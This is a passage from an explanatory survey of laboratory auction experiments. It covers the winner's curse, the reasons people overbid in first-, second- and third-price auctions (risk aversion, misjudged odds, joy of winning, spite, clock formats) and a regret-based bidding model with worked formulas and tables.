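The equilibrium profit with ε = 24 is about 6.90, so bidders did badly everywhere, but they lost much less when the clock made it obvious that they were about to win. The averages may exaggerate the difference, because ε was only 12 in one session of the ordinary Dutch auction, where the same proportional error lost less money. The difference was still large and highly significant when Levin and colleagues measured each winning bid's discount as a share of ε. Similar auctions with private values showed no such difference, which suggests that a falling price doesn't make people more cautious in general.

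The result supports the reasoning account, and it also fits Cohen and Li's sequential version of cursed equilibrium.

### Asking the right question and answering it

A bidder who imagines winning still has to work out how much to deduct from their signal. With six bidders and ε = 24, the bidder with the highest signal should subtract about 17 to estimate the item's value. Levin and colleagues use "non-probabilistic reasoning" for the ability to see that winning matters, and "Bayesian updating" (revising a probability correctly in the light of evidence) for the ability to judge the size of the correction. They measured both abilities with card puzzles before the auctions.

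In one puzzle, one card is black on both sides and another is black on one side and white on the other. The experimenter picks a card at random and puts it down with a random side up. If that side is black, the chance that the hidden side is also black is two-thirds, because two of the three black sides belong to the all-black card, but most people said it was one-half.

For the other skill, subjects had to say how much an expert should pay to see the upper side before guessing the color of the hidden one, with a prize of 60 euros for a correct guess. The expert should pay nothing, because black is the best guess whatever the color of the upper side. If the upper side is white, the hidden side must be black, and if it is black, the hidden side is still probably black. Subjects could work this out without exact probabilities, but many gave answers that were far too high.

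People who did better on either kind of puzzle took larger discounts in the sealed-bid and silent Dutch auctions, even after Levin and colleagues controlled for their college entrance test scores. The puzzle scores did not predict bids in the private-value auctions, where there is no winner's curse to correct. Both skills therefore seem to matter. The evidence is better for Bayesian updating, since Levin and colleagues concede that the question about the expert probably doesn't measure the kind of reasoning an auction requires.

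Koch and Penczynski compared a common-value auction with a version in which bidders did not have to condition on winning. They concluded that a good model cannot assume either that people hold correct beliefs about others or that they condition correctly. Very few of their subjects reasoned far enough in the ordinary auction to base a decision on beliefs. People who never ask what winning implies may not think much about how rivals bid either, so the failure of reasoning can hide any false beliefs they hold.

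Charness, Levin and David Schmeidler removed the private signals instead. All their bidders saw the same information but could interpret it differently. The experimenters also asked each bidder to estimate the item's value. Bidders still suffered the winner's curse, and many bid more than their own estimate. Failing to condition on winning would explain bids up to the estimate, but not above it.

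### When the unknown is a probability

Neither account predicts the difference that Kathleen Ngangoué and Andrew Schotter found between two versions of an auction in *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle*. Bidders competed in groups of four for a lottery ticket that paid either a prize or nothing. In the common-value version, they knew the chance that the ticket would pay and received signals about the size of the prize, while in the other version they knew the size of the prize and received signals about the chance.

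Suppose a ticket has a known 60 percent chance of paying a prize of unknown size, and a bidder's signal of the prize is 50. The ticket seems to be worth 30. So does a ticket with a known prize of 60 and a signal that the chance of winning it is 50 percent. If signals can be off by up to 10, the break-even bid is 26.40 in both cases and the equilibrium bid is about 24. On this scale, the 107 students in the experiment tended to bid above 30 when they didn't know the prize and below 24 when they didn't know the chance of winning it.

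Cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking predict the same bids for both tickets, because rivals' bids depend on their signals in the same way in both auctions. Contingent reasoning is also equally hard in both, so bidders who neglect it should bid 30 for either ticket.

Ngangoué and Schotter ran three more experiments, with 253 other students, to find out where the difference came from. When people stated what a ticket was worth to them outside an auction, they valued both kinds at about the average payoff. When they competed for the tickets, they greatly overestimated the value of those with an unknown prize. They also expected their rivals to overbid for these tickets, which kept them from bidding below their inflated estimates. Helping them estimate the value reduced the overbidding.

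Much of the overpayment in this experiment therefore came from how bidders judged the item's worth before thinking about rivals, a step that both accounts take for granted. The results don't show that people reason well about probabilities, because bidders who didn't know the chance of winning the prize underestimated the competition and so may have bid close to equilibrium for the wrong reasons.

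### Overbidding without a curse

Some of the overbidding in common-value auctions may be unrelated to what winning implies about the item's value. Turocy and Cason's experiment allows a comparison with private-value auctions, where a winner's curse is impossible. The comparison is direct because the equilibrium bid in their first-price auctions is half the bidder's signal whether values are private (a weight of zero on the rival's signal) or common (a weight of a half).

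| Weight on the rival's signal | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price paid | £4.66 | £4.92 | £4.29 |
| Price at equilibrium | £3.40 | £3.40 | £3.40 |
| Price if everyone is fully cursed | £3.40 | £3.80 | £4.20 |

People overbid more with private values than with a common value. Cursedness still affected the bids of people with low signals. In the last 20 rounds, the typical bid for signals of £2 or less was 0.67 times the signal with private values, about equal to the signal when the weight was a quarter, and 1.45 times the signal with a common value. The difference between the last two ratios could be due to chance.

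A bidder who bids higher pays more in auctions they would have won anyway, and people seemed to neglect this cost. Someone who simply maximizes expected profit gives it a weight of 1. Turocy and Cason's estimates of the weight averaged 0.54 with private values, 0.35 in the intermediate case and 0.61 with a common value. When values are private and people bid below them, the model is equivalent to one in which people regret paying more than they needed to, but regret missing a profitable purchase more strongly.

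Over the 40 rounds, bidders learned to give this cost more weight, but their estimated cursedness did not improve similarly. Those who ignored what winning implied generally continued to do so. Risk aversion could also make bidders act as if they cared too little about paying more, but only with private values. In the common-value version of this auction, risk attitudes should not affect the equilibrium bid, yet bidders still gave the cost too little weight.

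## Why do people bid too high when they know what the item is worth to them?

Bidders who know their own values cannot suffer the winner's curse, yet most of their bids in first-price auctions are above the risk-neutral equilibrium. James Cox, Bruce Roberson and Vernon Smith found in 1982 that winning bids were significantly higher than this equilibrium. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) reported in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* that the winners also differed significantly from one another in their bid/value ratios.

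The overbidding is common and expensive. In Kagel and Levin's 1993 experiment, 78 percent of first-price bids were above the benchmark with five bidders and 61 percent with ten. In one series of experiments by Cox, Smith and Walker, subjects earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, compared with the $48.42 they would have earned by bidding at the benchmark.

### Risk aversion

Economists first explained these bids with risk aversion. A higher bid works like insurance, since the bidder accepts a smaller profit from winning in exchange for a better chance of winning.

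In the standard model, a profit of x gives the bidder a utility of x^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A bidder with ρ = 1 is risk-neutral, and a lower ρ means more risk aversion. For example, someone with ρ = 0.5 would be equally happy with a sure $5 or a 50% chance of $20, because √5 is half of √20.

Suppose again that values are uniform from zero and that rivals bid a fixed fraction of their values. The chance of winning is then proportional to b^(N − 1), as in the risk-neutral case, and the bidder maximizes

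b^(N − 1) × (v − b)^ρ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (N − 1)(v − b) = ρb, so the best bid is

b = v(N − 1)/(N − 1 + ρ).

With three bidders, a bidder who values the item at 60 and has ρ = 0.5 should bid 60 × 2/2.5 = 48, compared with 40 for a risk-neutral bidder. If the rivals bid two-thirds of their values, raising the bid from 40 to 48 increases the chance of winning from 36 to 52 percent but cuts the profit from winning from 20 to 12. Average profit falls from 7.20 to 6.22, but expected utility rises from 1.61 to 1.80.

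People differ in how much they overbid, so a single ρ for everyone won't do. Cox, Smith and Walker (1988), in *Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions*, gave each bidder their own ρ and found general support for this model in 47 experiments, but not for the version in which everybody has the same ρ. (When bidders differ, the formula above holds only up to the highest bid that the least risk-averse bidder would make.)

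Other evidence also supports the model. In *Auctions*, a survey of experiments, Kagel and Levin (2008) describe how Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu compared four models using data from first-price auctions. Equilibrium bidding with risk aversion fitted best after they dropped the top 5 percent of bids. The risk-neutral model fitted reasonably well with six bidders but not with three.

However, a good fit is weak evidence for the model. With three bidders, any bid/value ratio from two-thirds to one can be produced by some ρ between 0 and 1, so the model can fit almost anyone who overbids without bidding above their value. Better tests come from situations where risk aversion should lower bids or not affect them.

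### When risk-averse bidders should bid less

In a third-price auction, the equilibrium bid is above the bidder's value, so the winner may pay more than the item is worth to them. Risk-averse bidders give this possible loss more weight and so bid less. Kagel and Levin compared bids with the risk-neutral benchmark in all three sealed-bid formats, treating bids within 5 cents of the benchmark as equal to it.

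| Format | Effect of risk aversion on bids | Bids above benchmark, 5 bidders | Bids above benchmark, 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Higher | 78% | 61% |
| Second-price | None | 67% | 58% |
| Third-price | Lower | 38% | 60% |

The third-price results fit risk aversion with five bidders but not with ten. Kagel and Levin suggest that people are risk-averse and also make mistakes. They worked out third-price auction bids for someone whose aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth. If that person would trade an even chance of $20 for about $5.70 and values the item at $20, they bid $25.11 with five bidders, $1.56 below the benchmark. With ten bidders, they bid $22.23, only 27 cents below the benchmark, so a small mistake is enough to push the bid above it.

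The researchers were thinking of mistakes like those in their second-price auctions. But after they subtracted the average second-price overbid from the third-price bids with ten bidders, 51 percent of those bids were still above the benchmark. The share of bids in large markets that were too high also varied between groups. It was below half in two of the five third-price series and highest, at 85 percent, among people with no earlier auction experience.

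A second test was based on the US Environmental Protection Agency's annual auctions of permits to emit sulfur dioxide, in which the sellers who asked the lowest prices received the highest bids. Cason (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Seller Incentives in the EPA's Emission Trading*, reversed the roles so that buyers faced the sellers' incentives. The highest bidder won if their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, and paid that price rather than their bid.

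If the price is drawn uniformly between zero and the winning bid, the winner pays half of their bid on average, so it is profitable to bid above value. The risk-neutral equilibrium bid is 2Nv/(N + 1), which is 1.5 times the value with three bidders and 1.71 times with six. Such a bid can win at a loss, and risk aversion lowered the equilibrium bid in every version of the model that Cason examined. But people bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium when their rivals were human, and did not differ systematically from it when their rivals were computers that played the equilibrium. Risk aversion predicts bids below the risk-neutral equilibrium in both cases. Cason suggests that people may have been responding to a few aggressive rivals.

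### Measuring the risk aversion or removing the risk

If people overbid because they are risk-averse, the same people should avoid risk elsewhere. In 2000 Mark Isaac and Duncan James compared subjects' bids in first-price auctions with the prices the same subjects put on gambles. To get those prices, they used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which a person names the lowest price they would accept for a gamble and sells it if a randomly drawn price is at least that high. The best strategy is to name one's true valuation.

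On average, subjects looked risk-averse in the auctions but risk-neutral or mildly risk-loving in the pricing task. Those who looked the most risk-averse in the auctions also tended to look more risk-loving in the pricing task, which Kagel and Levin call "rather astonishing" in their survey. One of the two measures must reflect something besides risk aversion. It could be the pricing task, which resembles a second-price auction, where people often miss the best strategy.

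Experimenters can also pay bidders in lottery tickets. If each point of profit adds the same amount to the chance of winning a fixed prize, a bidder who maximizes expected utility should be risk-neutral in points, whatever their attitude to money. In experiments by James Walker, Smith and Cox, overbidding persisted among subjects chosen because their earlier bids had fitted the risk-aversion model well. Half of the inexperienced subjects bid about as a risk-neutral bidder would, more than twice the share under ordinary payment, but most of those subjects no longer did so when they came back. John Kagel and Alvin Roth took these results as evidence against risk aversion. Cox and colleagues replied that people may handle a simple gamble sensibly and still be confused by a gamble whose prize is another gamble.

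Averaging the results of several auctions is a simpler way to reduce risk. In *A Direct Test of Risk Aversion and Regret in First Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2009) had 240 students bid against two computers programmed to bid two-thirds of their values. Some students were paid for one auction per bid. For others, each bid counted in ten separate auctions, and they received the average profit. Averaging makes the payoff much less variable, so a risk-averse person should bid less.

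Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok compared students paid for one auction with students paid the average from several. To give both groups the same information, they showed some of the students paid for one auction the results of nine more that did not count. These students had an average bid/value ratio of 0.720 across four feedback conditions. Based on their bids, the risk-aversion model predicted a ratio of 0.699 under averaged payments. The actual ratio was 0.726, and averaging payments lowered the ratio in only one of the four conditions. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok attribute the overbidding to regret rather than risk aversion. Even if they are wrong about regret, their results are evidence against risk aversion.

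### Do the errors cost enough to matter?

Bidders may also bid too high because they have little reason to be accurate. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that experimenters should judge people by the expected profit they give up rather than by how far their bids are from the benchmark. On this measure, Harrison found too little evidence to reject the simple equilibrium models.

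Cox and colleagues objected to Harrison's use of the median loss. In a group of four, a bidder with a value in the middle of the range wins only one auction in eight at equilibrium, so even a bad bid costs little on average. Daniel Friedman similarly pointed out that, by Harrison's reasoning, the losses would be negligible even if four or more people bid at random between zero and their value. The winning bids, which do affect earnings, were also too high. In 1992, Harrison accepted that losses were no more important to study than bids.

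Cox and colleagues also had evidence from experiments that tripled profits or multiplied them by as much as 20. If people overbid because mistakes cost them little, higher stakes should bring their bids closer to the benchmark. Bids did not change significantly, and the small change at the highest stakes was toward even higher bids. The risk-aversion model is consistent with this result because multiplying all profits by the same number changes the utility of every bid by the same proportion, so the best bid stays the same.

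Harrison's point still applies to some bids. Cox and colleagues report that when people's values are in the lowest fifth of the range, a minority make "throwaway" bids near zero or, less often, near or above their value. The point also helps interpret Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's results. When their subjects saw and were paid for a single auction per bid, the bid/value ratio averaged 0.74. Always bidding that fraction would have reduced expected profit by only about 4 percent. The subjects earned about a fifth less than the benchmark strategy would have, so most of the loss must have come from bids scattered around the average, or from bad luck.

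The low cost of bidding mistakes explains why bids are scattered more easily than why most are too high. In the example with three bidders and a value of 60, bidding 8 too high costs 0.98 on average, while bidding 8 too low costs 0.75. Careless bidders should therefore bid too low slightly more often than too high.

Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey tested in 2002 whether noisy choice explains overbidding, using pairs of bidders who each had one of six possible values for the item. Two treatments had the same equilibrium bids, but bidding too high cost more in one and bidding too low cost more in the other. People overbid in both, so noisy choice alone couldn't explain the results. A model that combined noisy choice with risk aversion fitted well, with an estimated risk-aversion parameter (ρ) of about 0.5 in each treatment.

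The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that people as cautious over a few dollars as that estimate implies would turn down extremely favorable large gambles, if they judged every gamble by its effect on their total wealth. Goeree and his coauthors answer that people judge each gamble by its own gains and losses. If so, their ρ describes behavior in one experiment, not a person's general attitude to risk.

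### Misjudged chances of winning

A bidder who underestimates the chance of winning can look risk-averse. Suppose a risk-neutral bidder treats every probability as if it were squared, so that a 36 percent chance counts as 13 percent. With three bidders and a value of 60, this bidder also bids 48, the same as someone who judges the odds correctly and has ρ = 0.5. In general, raising probabilities to the power γ has the same effect on the bid as setting ρ = 1/γ, so researchers cannot use bids in ordinary auctions to distinguish the two explanations.

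In 2003, Robert Dorsey and Laura Razzolini had each subject bid in an auction against three computers and make equivalent choices between lotteries that stated the chance of winning and the profit. When the item's value to the subject was in the lower three-quarters of the range, average choices were the same in both tasks. At higher values, people bid more in the auction than their lottery choices implied, but this gap disappeared when they were shown their chance of winning the auction.

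Misjudging the odds of winning therefore seems to raise the bids of people who value the item highly, who are the most likely to win. It doesn't explain the overbidding at middle values, where people chose the same way after seeing the odds. Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich, using similar methods, concluded that biased beliefs about the odds were the main cause of overbidding and risk aversion a lesser one.

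A recent test allows for a more realistic bias that psychologists often find, in which people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, recruited 208 people online to bid against one computer, whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to a ceiling. For each of six item values up to 500, each person bid once with a ceiling of 300 and once with a ceiling of 400 or 500.

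A risk-neutral bidder bids halfway between 100 and their value. This is never more than 300, so the ceiling makes no difference. A risk-averse bidder with ρ = 0.5 and a value of 500 would like to bid about 367, but if the ceiling is 300, a bid of 300 is sure to win, so there is no reason to bid more. Risk aversion therefore predicts that some people will bid exactly 300 with the low ceiling and more with the high one. The bias in weighting chances predicts that, for some values, people will bid less with the high ceiling than with the low one.

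Haruvy and colleagues counted a person as fitting a theory if no more than two of their six pairs of bids went against it. On this basis, 43 people fitted risk aversion and 65 fitted the bias, with 21 fitting both. Another 19 did not change their bids, as risk neutrality predicts. The remaining 102 fitted none of these. For most of the six values, the most common pattern was a bid below 300 with the low ceiling and above 300 with the high one, which contradicts both theories. People may have used the ceiling as a guide to a reasonable bid. The stakes were also very small, since an item valued at 500 was worth 50 cents.

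### Joy of winning and spite

People may enjoy winning in itself. If winning is worth an extra w to a bidder, the best bid becomes

(v + w)(N − 1)/(N − 1 + ρ).

Cox and colleagues tested this formula in auctions against computers by adding a fixed sum to the winner's profit or subtracting one. Bids moved in the predicted direction in 35 of 45 cases. This means that people respond sensibly to a cash bonus for winning, but it doesn't establish that they feel something similar in an ordinary auction.

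The formula also predicts the largest overbids, relative to value, when values are low. A risk-neutral bidder with two rivals and w = 6 would bid 8 for an item worth 6. But in Dorsey and Razzolini's auctions, average bids were close to the benchmark at low values and rose above it at middle ones. Goeree and his coauthors found that joy of winning alone fitted their data quite well, though not as well as risk aversion, and that adding it to risk aversion did not improve the fit.

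Spite could have a similar effect. A bidder who dislikes seeing a rival make money has a reason to bid more in a first-price auction, because a higher bid makes the rival less likely to win. But Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's subjects overbid against computers, which they had no reason to spite. Two other experiments covered in Kagel and Levin's survey found no difference between bids against people and bids against computers playing the equilibrium. Cason did find a difference, but in an auction with unusual rules.

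Spite is a more plausible explanation in second-price auctions, where a losing bid can set the price the winner pays. James Andreoni, Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim found that 77 percent of second-price bids equaled the bidder's value when people didn't know their rivals' values. When they did know, many more overbid, presumably because they could see when it was safe to make a stronger rival pay more. But when David Cooper and Hanming Fang gave bidders imprecise information about a rival's value, more bids equaled the bidder's own value, especially when the information was more accurate.

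### Overbidding in second-price auctions

Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, which removes most of the reasons to bid higher. Yet in Kagel and Levin's auctions with five bidders, 67 percent of bids were above value, 27 percent were within 5 cents of it and 6 percent were lower. Risk aversion can't explain the high bids. If anything, it should lower them, as *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) shows in a more general model. When bidders know what they will have if they lose, a higher second-price bid exposes them to more risk if they win, so greater risk aversion favors lower bids.

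People mostly bid a roughly fixed amount, about $1, above their values. Kagel and Levin think bidders were under the illusion that a higher bid improves the chance of winning at little cost. Bidders rarely learned from experience to stop overbidding. With five bidders, winners lost money in a quarter of the auctions, so an individual bidder lost money in only about one auction in 20. Only 2 of 21 subjects bid exactly their value in at least the last five rounds. In some earlier experiments, people reportedly learned the best strategy, but the rules prohibited bids above value.

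People seem to overbid less when overbidding costs them more. Jason Shogren, Gregory Parkhurst and Christopher McIntosh compared ordinary second-price auctions with a tournament, in which the person with the highest total profit after 20 rounds won $120 and the lowest three got $5 each. For values between 0 and 20, the average overbid was 6.28 in the ordinary auctions and 0.96 in the tournament. Some enormous bids inflated the average for the ordinary auctions, though, and the share of auctions won by the person with the highest value rose only from 43 to 55 percent. Cooper and Fang likewise found that people were less likely to overbid after losing money that way, but that such losses were rare.

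People with auction experience outside the laboratory still make mistakes, but they bid too low about as often as too high. Rodney Garratt, Mark Walker and John Wooders invited regular eBay traders to a second-price auction. Only 21 percent of their bids equaled their values, a smaller share than among Kagel and Levin's students, while 41 percent were too low and 38 percent too high. People who had sold items on eBay were especially likely to bid too low, perhaps because a reseller has to buy an item for less than it is worth.

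### Why a clock helps

Overbidding nearly disappears in ascending clock auctions. Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Levin reported in 1987 that people overbid for a few rounds and then settled on dropping out when the price reached their value. Joy of winning and spite don't easily explain this, because both should be just as strong when bidders watch a clock. A more likely explanation is that the clock makes the mistake easier to see. Someone who stays in after the price has passed their value can only win at a loss, whereas a sealed bid above value usually wins at a profit or makes no difference.

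In 2017 Shengwu Li turned this intuition into a theory. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of departing from it, counting from the point where the two first differ. Suppose the item is worth 60 to a bidder and the price in a clock auction has reached 60. Leaving earns zero and staying can't earn more, so leaving meets this test. Bidding 60 in a sealed second-price auction is not obviously dominant, because it might earn nothing, while a bid of 70 might earn nearly 60 if the rivals bid very little. To see that 60 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids the rivals might make, which is contingent reasoning. In Li's experiment, bids were closer to the best strategy in the clock auction than in the sealed one, as the theory predicts.

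Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated the experiment in 2022 and added three formats in between, to find out which feature of the clock was responsible. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock run up to determine the result. This alone brought bids significantly closer to values. So did telling people when their rivals dropped out. But letting people decide during the auction when to leave had no significant effect, even though it is the one change that makes the strategy obviously dominant.

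## How would regret change a bid?

Bidders may anticipate both winner's regret, over paying too much, and loser's regret, over missing a profit. If they mind missing a profit more, they should bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium even if they are not risk-averse.

The idea comes from regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. In this theory, people care not only about what they get, as in expected-utility theory, but also about what they would have got from the option they turned down. As Filiz and Ozbay summarize Bell's argument, people feel regret only if they learn how the other option turned out, and anticipate it only if they know beforehand that they will find out. Bell used the theory to explain why people both gamble and buy insurance, and suggested that someone who pays to avoid regret may look risk-averse.

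Engelbrecht-Wiggans brought this theory to auctions, where a bidder's rejected options are all the other possible bids. The main result was that regret does not change bids if losers learn the winning price and both kinds of regret weigh equally. Engelbrecht-Wiggans thought winner's regret might weigh more in practice, which would lower bids and hurt the seller. Later researchers used the same model to explain high bids by assuming loser's regret weighs more.

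### A formula for the bid

Suppose a bidder with value v bids b, and the highest rival bid is z. Each dollar left on the table costs the bidder α in winner's regret, and each dollar of missed profit costs β in loser's regret. The bidder's utility is

- v − b − α(b − z) after winning,
- −β(v − z) after losing to a bid below v,
- 0 after losing to a bid above v.

Raising the bid by a cent has two effects. In the auctions the bidder would have won anyway, it costs a cent and leaves another cent on the table, so the cost is 1 + α times what it would be without regret. It also turns a few narrow losses into wins. Each of these earns v − b and avoids a regret of β(v − b), so the benefit is 1 + β times what it would be without regret. The best bid therefore depends only on the ratio

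ρ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If rivals' values are uniform from zero and they bid a fixed fraction of them, the two effects balance when (N − 1)(v − b) = ρb. The best bid is then

b = v(N − 1)/(N − 1 + ρ).

*Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, 2008) derives this formula, which holds for bids up to the highest a rival could make. It also gives the equilibrium bid if all bidders have the same weights. The table applies it to three bidders and a value of 60.

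| Kind of regret | α | β | ρ | Best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Loser's only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 48 |
| Both, loser's heavier | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 43.64 |
| Both, equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Winner's only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 30 |

To see why loser's regret raises the bid, suppose the two rivals bid two-thirds of their values. Bidding 48 instead of 40 lowers the average profit from 7.20 to 6.22, but it cuts the average missed profit from 4.20 to 1.68. With β = 1, the reduction in regret outweighs the lost profit. But the higher bid also increases the average amount left on the table from 4.80 to 8.29, so a bidder who also feels some winner's regret will bid only about 44.

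Filiz and Ozbay's formula is a special case. For four bidders who feel only loser's regret (N = 4 and α = 0), the bid/value ratio becomes

(3 + 3β)/(4 + 3β).

In their experiment, people bid about 87% of their values when they knew that losers would see the winning bid. This implies a β of 1.23, which means that missing a dollar of profit would hurt somewhat more than earning a dollar would please.

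### One formula, several explanations

The bid formula is identical to the one for risk-averse bidders, in which ρ is the exponent in the utility function. With three bidders, someone with β = 1 and no winner's regret always bids 80 percent of their value, and so does a risk-averse bidder with ρ = 0.5. Filiz and Ozbay's subjects could likewise be risk-averse bidders with a ρ of about 0.45. Researchers therefore can't tell which explanation is right from bids in ordinary first-price auctions, however many they collect. They can't work out the two regret weights from these bids either, because an α of 0 with a β of 1 gives the same ρ as an α of 1 with a β of 3.

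*Regret in auctions* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, 2006) also considers regret with a fixed part and a part that grows with the amount of money. Bidders who feel a fixed amount of regret whenever they lose at an affordable price bid as if the item were worth slightly more. This gives the same formula as joy of winning.

They also show that if the weights on each kind of regret are fixed, a bidder's expected utility doesn't depend on what the bidder will learn afterwards, because the bidder can work out the average regret in advance. Announcing the other bids can therefore affect bidding only by changing how much bidders care about each kind of regret or how they estimate it.

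Engelbrecht-Wiggans suggested one way that feedback about the winning bid could affect bidding through regret. Suppose a loser values the item at 50 and the winning bid was equally likely to be 40 or 70. A loser who sees the winning bid regrets missing a gain of 10 half the time. One who doesn't see it may compare 50 with the average winning bid of 55 and feel no regret. Whether feedback changes bids is disputed. Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2013), in *Does anticipated regret really matter?*, found no systematic effect in a large sample.

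### Where regret and risk aversion disagree

Other auctions and tasks can distinguish between the explanations without varying the feedback. The table compares predicted and actual bids with the risk-neutral benchmark. The predictions assume that loser's regret is stronger than winner's regret. The last row covers the price people ask for a gamble.

| Auction or task | Risk aversion predicts | Regret predicts | What people did |
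|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Second-price | No change | No change | Higher |
| Ascending clock | No change | No change | Little change after a few rounds |
| Third-price, 5 bidders | Lower | Higher | Mostly lower |
| Third-price, 10 bidders | Lower | Higher | Mostly higher |
| Cason's random price, human rivals | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Cason's random price, computer rivals | Lower | Higher | No clear difference |
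| Selling a gamble | Lower | Higher | Same or slightly higher |

In a second-price auction, a winner has no reason for regret, because a lower winning bid would not have reduced the price. A loser who bid their full value could not have made a profit by bidding more. Bidding one's value therefore remains the best strategy, as Filiz and Ozbay prove for loser's regret. They acknowledge that their theory does not explain the overbidding that Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987. Regret could still explain first-price bids if second-price overbidding is a separate mistake.

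Revenue equivalence also no longer holds when bidders feel regret. With three bidders and values from 0 to 100, increasing β from 0 to 1 raises the average price in a first-price auction from 50 to 60, while the average price in a second-price auction stays at 50.

In a third-price auction, the winner can pay more than the item is worth, which creates another kind of regret. Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2010), in *Anticipated loser regret in third price auctions*, leave out this winner's regret. They find that loser's regret alone raises bids above the benchmark, which they describe as consistent with the experiments. Kagel and Levin's data support their finding for groups of ten but not for groups of five.

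Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok try to explain both results with regret over bad purchases. They calculate that, at the benchmark, the winner's expected loss (counting profitable wins as zero) is more than twice as large with five bidders as with ten. In Kagel and Levin's auctions, it is about 76 cents with five bidders and 32 cents with ten. Regret over bad purchases could therefore lower bids more in the smaller groups.

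This explanation works only if the weights on the two regrets change with group size. When a third-price bidder raises a bid slightly, some of the extra wins are profitable and some are not. At the benchmark, these profits and losses cancel out on average for any number of bidders. Loser's regret adds weight to the profits, and regret over bad purchases adds weight to the losses. If the weights are fixed, whichever regret has more weight moves bids in the same direction in groups of every size. People may well care more about bad purchases when the losses are larger, but a theory that lets the weights change could have explained the opposite result too.

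The random-price results raise a similar problem. Giving more weight to loser's regret explains why Cason's subjects bid high against people, but it should also have made them bid high against computers.

Regret does better with Isaac and James's puzzle, in which people who looked risk-averse in auctions looked risk-loving when they priced gambles. Their gamble paid $4 or nothing with equal probability. Someone who sells it may regret missing the $4, and someone who keeps it may regret turning down the money. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok treat the first as loser's regret and the second as winner's regret, and find that the best asking price is

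4/(1 + ρ) dollars.

Without regret, a person would ask for $2, the gamble's average payoff. A person with a ρ of 0.5 because of regret would ask for $2.67 and look risk-loving, although the same ρ makes them look risk-averse in an auction. If the ρ of 0.5 came from risk aversion, they would ask for only $1.

If risk aversion explained both tasks, plotting subjects' two risk measures against each other would give a slope of 1. After removing one outlier, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok estimate a slope of −0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.58 to −0.01. Regret correctly predicts a negative slope, averaging −0.48. But the fit is loose because the interval is wide, and the predicted measure is significantly higher than the fitted line for the people who look most risk-averse in auctions.

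People's choice of auction is also consistent with regret aversion. Radosveta Ivanova-Stenzel and Timothy Salmon found that more bidders chose an ascending auction over a first-price one than risk aversion could explain. An ascending auction leaves little to regret, since the winner pays just enough to win and a loser who stayed in up to their value missed no chance to profit.

### Removing the risk but not the regret

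Another way to separate the explanations is to make a first-price auction less risky. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok did this in the 2009 experiment described earlier by paying some students the average profit from ten auctions. Under the regret formula, averaging should not change bids, because the average profit and average regret from any bid stay the same.

Bids fell in only one of the four feedback conditions, the one where students learned nothing except whether they had won. Their bid/value ratio fell from 0.727 to 0.715, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other three conditions, the ratio rose slightly and was significantly higher than the risk-aversion model predicted.

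Misjudged odds are also an unlikely explanation, because students saw their chance of winning before they confirmed each bid. In the 2008 experiment, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok hid this information from another 49 students, and bids did not change significantly. But those 49 students saw the results of ten auctions after every decision, so they could have learned the odds from experience.

The payment test has a weakness. Every student made 100 decisions that counted, and those paid for one auction per decision earned about 11 cents from each. Students who thought about their total earnings would therefore have faced little risk under either payment rule, and would have had little reason to overbid. The result still counts against the standard model, in which people judge each auction separately.

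The payment test is stronger evidence against risk aversion than for regret. Joy of winning also predicts that averaging makes no difference.

### When losers earn money too

In most experiments, losers earn nothing. Turocy and Watson (2011), in *Reservation Values and Regret in Laboratory First-Price Auctions*, suspected that this makes people too eager to win. They had 54 students at Texas A&M University bid in groups of three for 60 rounds. Half bid in an ordinary first-price auction with values of up to $6. The other half played shoppers who bought an item worth $6.20 to them in every round. The winner bought it in the auction at their own bid, and each loser bought it elsewhere at a known "outside price" that differed between bidders.

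For example, suppose a student with an outside price of $4.50 bids $3.50. They end up with $2.70 if they win and $1.70 if they lose, so they gain a dollar by winning. A student in the ordinary auction who has a value of $4.50 and bids $3.50 also gains a dollar by winning, so the risk-neutral equilibrium is the same in both versions. After each round, students in both versions saw the winning bid.

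| | Ordinary auction | Auction with outside prices | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average winning bid | $3.77 | $3.40 | $3.03 |
| Winning bid as a share of the highest value or outside price | 0.851 | 0.769 | 0.667 |

The new version removed about half of the overbidding. There were only three sessions of each kind, but the highest average among the outside-price sessions (0.779) was well below the lowest among the ordinary ones (0.846). The payment rules also differed. Students in the ordinary auctions received their earnings from all 60 rounds plus $5, while the others received theirs from seven randomly chosen rounds.

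Risk aversion also predicts lower bids in the new version, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who will earn money anyway, but it doesn't predict the pattern of the students' bids. Turocy and Watson show that people with low outside prices should bid about two-thirds of that price, whatever their attitude to risk, and that risk-averse people should bid a larger fraction as the outside price rises. Instead, students overbid at low outside prices about as much as in the ordinary auction, and their bids leveled off at high outside prices.

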